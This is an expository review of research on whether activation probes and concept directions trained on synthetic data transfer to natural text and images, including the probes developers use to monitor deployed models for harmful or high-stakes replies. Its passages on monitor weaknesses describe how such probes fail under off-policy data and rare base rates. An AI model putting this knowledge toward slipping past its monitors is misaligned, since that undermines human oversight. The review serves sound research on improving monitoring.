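Suppose a tense probe trained on template sentences scores 99% on new template sentences but only 80% on newspaper sentences. Either the model represents tense less clearly in newspaper text, or the probe uses a direction that works only for templates. To find out which, the researcher trains another probe on labelled newspaper sentences and tests both probes on the same unseen newspaper sentences.

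If the newspaper probe scores 97%, the activations contain the tense of newspaper sentences, and the template probe scores lower because of its training data. If the newspaper probe also scores about 80%, the limit comes from the model, the type of probe or the labels, which could well be wrong if a parser supplied them.

The comparison slightly favours the newspaper probe. In newspapers "yesterday" usually comes with the past tense, and a probe trained on newspaper text can use that shortcut in the test as well. A crossed set of templates is designed to remove such shortcuts, so part of the 17-point gap may come from shortcuts that the template probe did not learn.

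### From built text to natural text

Results on synthetic data can transfer well to natural text when the attribute depends on a single word. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied how Llama-2-7B combines the pieces of a split word, such as "ta" and "ble". They labeled each split word by whether the model ended up with nearly the same activations as for the whole word. A direction fitted on early-layer activations for isolated words had an AUROC of 0.94 on isolated words and 0.91 on new words in Wikipedia sentences. A direction fitted on the Wikipedia sentences reached 0.97.

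The gap widened in deeper layers, where a word's activations contain more information from the rest of the sentence. The test was also only partly natural, because Busigin and Pinter split the words artificially and kept only the fifth that the model reassembled best and the fifth it reassembled worst.

In a small experiment described in a forum post, abstract and concrete terms shared more SAE features in natural sentences than in templates. The author compared the features that ten abstract terms, such as "censorship", and ten concrete ones, such as "limestone", activated in a very small Gemma model. The overlap, which is the number of features active for both groups divided by the number active for either, was 0.06 with the original templates, which were worded differently for each group. It was 0.17 to 0.24 with neutral templates and 0.33 in about 280 Wikipedia sentences. The original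 templates had evidently exaggerated the separation between the groups. The Wikipedia figure isn't strictly comparable, because the author took activations at the word itself instead of at the end of the prompt.

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, report that probes trained on synthetic data failed on ordinary questions. The probes predicted how many more tokens a model would write in its answer. In two synthetic datasets, the model counted up to or down from a number no larger than 300. In five others, it answered ordinary questions, such as school mathematics problems. A probe trained on one kind of data passed a test on the other if its error was smaller than that of always guessing the test set's median. Probes trained on counting passed none of 22 tests on ordinary questions, while probes trained on ordinary questions passed 10 of 18 tests on counting.

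The results for Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics show that the model was not at fault:

| How the remaining length was predicted | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on school mathematics | 39 |
| Always guessing the median | 70 |
| Probe trained on counting down | 88 |
| Probe trained on counting up | 101 |

Merzouk and colleagues suggest that counting is too simple a task to single out the right direction. One number in the prompt fixes the length of the answer, so a probe can use any direction that tracks that number. In all three models, probes trained on counting down did worse than guessing the median even on counting up. This is probably because the last number written shows how much is left when a model counts down, but grows as the remaining answer shrinks when it counts up.

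The test is strict, because a probe trained on longer answers would fail it even if it ranked the positions correctly. The counting sets were also small, at 301 prompts each. But a probe trained on 800 reasoning problems passed on both counting tasks in Llama, so the sets' size alone doesn't explain the failure.

### Why some attributes need many kinds of example

Developers use probes to monitor deployed models, and they usually train them on conversations that other language models have written, because natural examples of harmful replies, for instance, are scarce. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how well this works for three attributes:

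- high-stakes: whether a lot depends on the situation under discussion
- harmful: whether following the assistant's reply could harm a person
- instruction: whether the reply does what the user asked

The tests used 6,462 conversations from fourteen sources, including doctor–patient dialogues and questions about a supplied document. Four language models wrote the training conversations from either general instructions, which gave a definition and one example, or detailed instructions, which also described the kinds of conversation in the tests. Checkervarty trained linear probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT with 10 to 590 of the training conversations, drawing eight random samples of each size.

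Probes trained on conversations from the test sources themselves reached an AUROC of about 0.98 for all three attributes. The activations therefore contain the attributes, and a lower score points to the generated data. These are averages over the four generators:

| Attribute | General instructions, 590 conversations | Detailed, 80 | Detailed, 590 | Trained on the test source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
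| High-stakes | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Harmful | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | at least 0.98 |
| Instruction | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

For high-stakes, 80 conversations were almost as good as 590. For instruction, the score at 590 conversations was still well below the ceiling. Adding more conversations of the wrong kinds could lower the score. With general instructions and Llama-3.3-70B as the generator, the instruction score fell from 0.78 at 80 conversations to 0.71 at 590.

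Instruction has six test sources and the other attributes have four each, so it might simply need more data to cover them. To check this, Checkervarty sorted the generated conversations by the source they were meant to resemble. For each source, one probe was trained only on the matching kind, one on all kinds, and one on all kinds except the matching one. The *half-gain size* is the number of training conversations that produces half of the total improvement. The table gives medians:

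| | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, matching kind only | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Half-gain size, all kinds | 8 | 18 | 117 |
| Improvement that remains without the matching kind | 95% | 90% | 67% |

Within a single kind of conversation, every attribute is about equally easy to learn, but the attributes differ in how much training on one kind helps with the others. A probe trained to recognise high stakes in surgical notes also recognises them in chats, whereas a probe trained to spot needless refusals doesn't detect replies that contradict a document. Natural conversations gave the same ranking of the three attributes, and a probe trained on natural refusals was near chance on every other instruction source.

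Checkervarty turns this into a rule for how much larger a mixed training set must be than one of the matching kind:

multiplier = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T),

where K is the number of kinds and T is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. If the kinds are interchangeable, T is 1 and so is the multiplier. If they have nothing in common, T is 0.5 and the multiplier is K. For natural instruction conversations, T is 0.59, so the rule gives 5.1, close to the measured median of 4.7. It was within a factor of two for 12 of 14 sources with natural conversations, but only for 8 of 13 with generated ones.

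The rule works less well on generated data partly because scores on generated conversations overstate how well probes transfer. High-stakes probes trained on one kind of generated conversation had an AUROC of 0.98 on the other kinds but 0.80 on the test sources. AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.73 for the harmful attribute and from 0.80 to 0.66 for instruction.

Generating more conversations in the same way does not close the remaining gap. The fitted learning curves levelled off at 0.84 to 0.96 for generated conversations and at 0.99 to 1.00 for natural conversations of the matching kind. For one source of harmful chats, a probe trained on conversations written to resemble that source did worse than one trained on the rest of the generated set, although natural conversations from the source were very useful for training. When a language model wrote the generation instructions after seeing samples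 from a source, the curve levelled off up to 0.23 higher.

A developer with no natural data should expect lower scores than these. Checkervarty used natural conversations to decide when to stop training, even for probes trained on generated ones, and knew the test sources when writing the detailed instructions. Some of the test conversations are also not wholly natural, because they contain standard refusals or replies that a language model rewrote. The attributes ranked in the same order on three smaller models, but three attributes are too few to show where a new one would rank.

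Checkervarty also reports a related result from Kirch and colleagues' *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2026). Off-policy data is text that the monitored model did not produce in its normal use. Kirch and colleagues found that the method of generating the data mattered most for behaviours defined by the intent behind a reply rather than its surface form. This is plausible, because a list has the same form whoever wrote it, whereas a false statement written on request may involve different activations from one meant to deceive. They concluded that closing the gap may take much more varied training data.

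### Generated images and photographs

Some findings from drawn scenes also hold for photographs, such as the share of DINOv3's activations that the labels explain. Others don't, such as the route that information about an object's position takes through a vision-language model.

*A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) compared generated and natural images as examples of the same attribute. The researchers chose 41 attributes, from textures such as "striped" to objects such as a pen, with 50 to 120 natural images each. Three image generators made 200 images of each attribute. For four image classifiers, the researchers computed an attribute's direction as the difference of means between images that show the attribute and unrelated images.

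The average cosine between the generated and natural directions was 0.54 for two of the generators and 0.59 for the third. The cosine varied by attribute, from 0.16–0.31 for "cast iron" to 0.70–0.82 for "guitarist".

The generated images were also less varied than the natural ones. Directions from two random halves of a generated set agreed more closely than directions from two equally large sets of natural images. A researcher could wrongly trust the generated direction more because of this agreement. Each generator received one wording for all textures and one for all objects, with only the name changed, so more varied requests might have helped.

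The similarity between CLIP's vectors for generated and natural images averaged 0.67 to 0.71, compared with 0.74 among natural images and 0.86 to 0.91 among generated ones. If these figures are comparable, the generated images are nearly as similar to the natural images as the natural images are to each other, and the main difference is that the generated images cluster more tightly.

Astolfi and colleagues then scored how much each attribute contributes to a classifier's decision, for example how much stripes contribute to "zebra". Switching from natural to generated examples changed the score by about 0.04 on average. Editing the attribute out of the classified images lowered the score based on natural examples by an average of 0.03. The choice of examples can therefore matter as much as the presence of the attribute, although rises and falls partly cancel out in the 0.03 average.

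The direction found with natural data isn't necessarily the right one. The instructions for generating images of objects asked for few background distractions, while photographs have backgrounds, so confounds in the photographs may explain some of the disagreement between the synthetic and natural directions.

### Limits that more data does not remove

A probe can detect only attributes that someone has chosen to label. Belinkov notes that this has limited much of the research to existing annotated datasets, which are often in English. Researchers who generate synthetic data don't need those datasets, but they still have to think of the attribute first. SAEs trained on natural text can reveal attributes that nobody had listed.

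Most synthetic datasets also use a few clearly separated categories. Template designers usually leave out sentences like "The train leaves tomorrow", which has a present-tense verb but describes the future. Natural test sets can also leave out ambiguous cases. Checkervarty's high-stakes tests used only conversations rated at most 3 or at least 8, so the ceiling of 0.98 doesn't apply to the ambiguous ones in between.

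The tests also contain equal numbers of positive and negative examples, unlike data in real use. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 90% of harmful replies while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. The probe would then raise about 55 false alarms for every harmful reply it catches.

Text generated by a language model has features specific to that model. Earlier research summarised in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) found that such text differs linguistically from human writing and amplifies biases. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chat models had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Its accuracy hardly fell when the words were shuffled, and stayed above 90% when another model rephrased or translated the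 texts.

If one model writes the examples for every label, a probe can't succeed by recognising the writer, but its direction may still reflect that model's particular way of expressing the attribute. Mixing examples from several generators doesn't reliably fix this. In Checkervarty's experiments, it helped the probes for "high-stakes", made no difference for "harmful" and made the instruction probes worse.

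Synthetic items can also be so odd that the model processes them in an unusual way. Strings like "dogs want of cats", which the grammar of Zhang and colleagues permits, rarely appear in training data, so a model's activations on them may be a poor guide to how it processes ordinary sentences. The effect can be modest. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a probe for the direction of cause and effect, trained on 160 prompts about real things, scored 0.84 and 0.91 on two sets of prompts about invented things, compared with 0.98 and 0.99 for probes trained on those sets. The prompts came from different datasets, so even this drop may not be due to the invented words.

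### Built data first, natural data second

Researchers who build their own data usually accept that it is artificial because they can control it. In *Sorting through the noise*, Pandia and Ettinger (2021) argue that synthetic items allow full control and complement natural datasets. They gave language models sentences such as "Sebastian lives in France" and checked whether the models could name the capital of Sebastian's country. Adding that Rowan lives in Indonesia made the models much less accurate, while adding that Rowan drives a car had little effect. To separate these effects, they needed thousands of items that differed only in the added words, which no collection of natural text would supply.

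Natural data can then show whether the finding holds more widely. This check requires text written by people, and text described as "naturalistic" may be synthetic. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026), probes trained on controlled sentences about spatial layouts did far better than chance on a "naturalistic" set, but that set was also synthetic, written by a language model. The result shows that the probes work on varied wording, but it doesn't establish that they work on human writing.

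In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate". They averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories, then subtracted the average over all emotions to get a direction for that emotion. Some of these directions responded to things other than emotion, so the researchers removed from them the main patterns of variation in the model's activations on emotionally neutral text.

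Sofroniew and colleagues then ran the model on large collections of other documents and conversations, and found that the passages that activated each direction most strongly illustrated the right emotion. This check can reveal that a direction responds to the wrong thing, but it can't show how many emotional passages the direction misses. They also acknowledge that some confounds from the stories probably remain.

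To test whether the emotion directions responded to meaning or only to emotional words, the researchers returned to synthetic prompts. In one, a user reports taking a painkiller for back pain, and only the number of milligrams changes. The activations along the emotion directions changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous.
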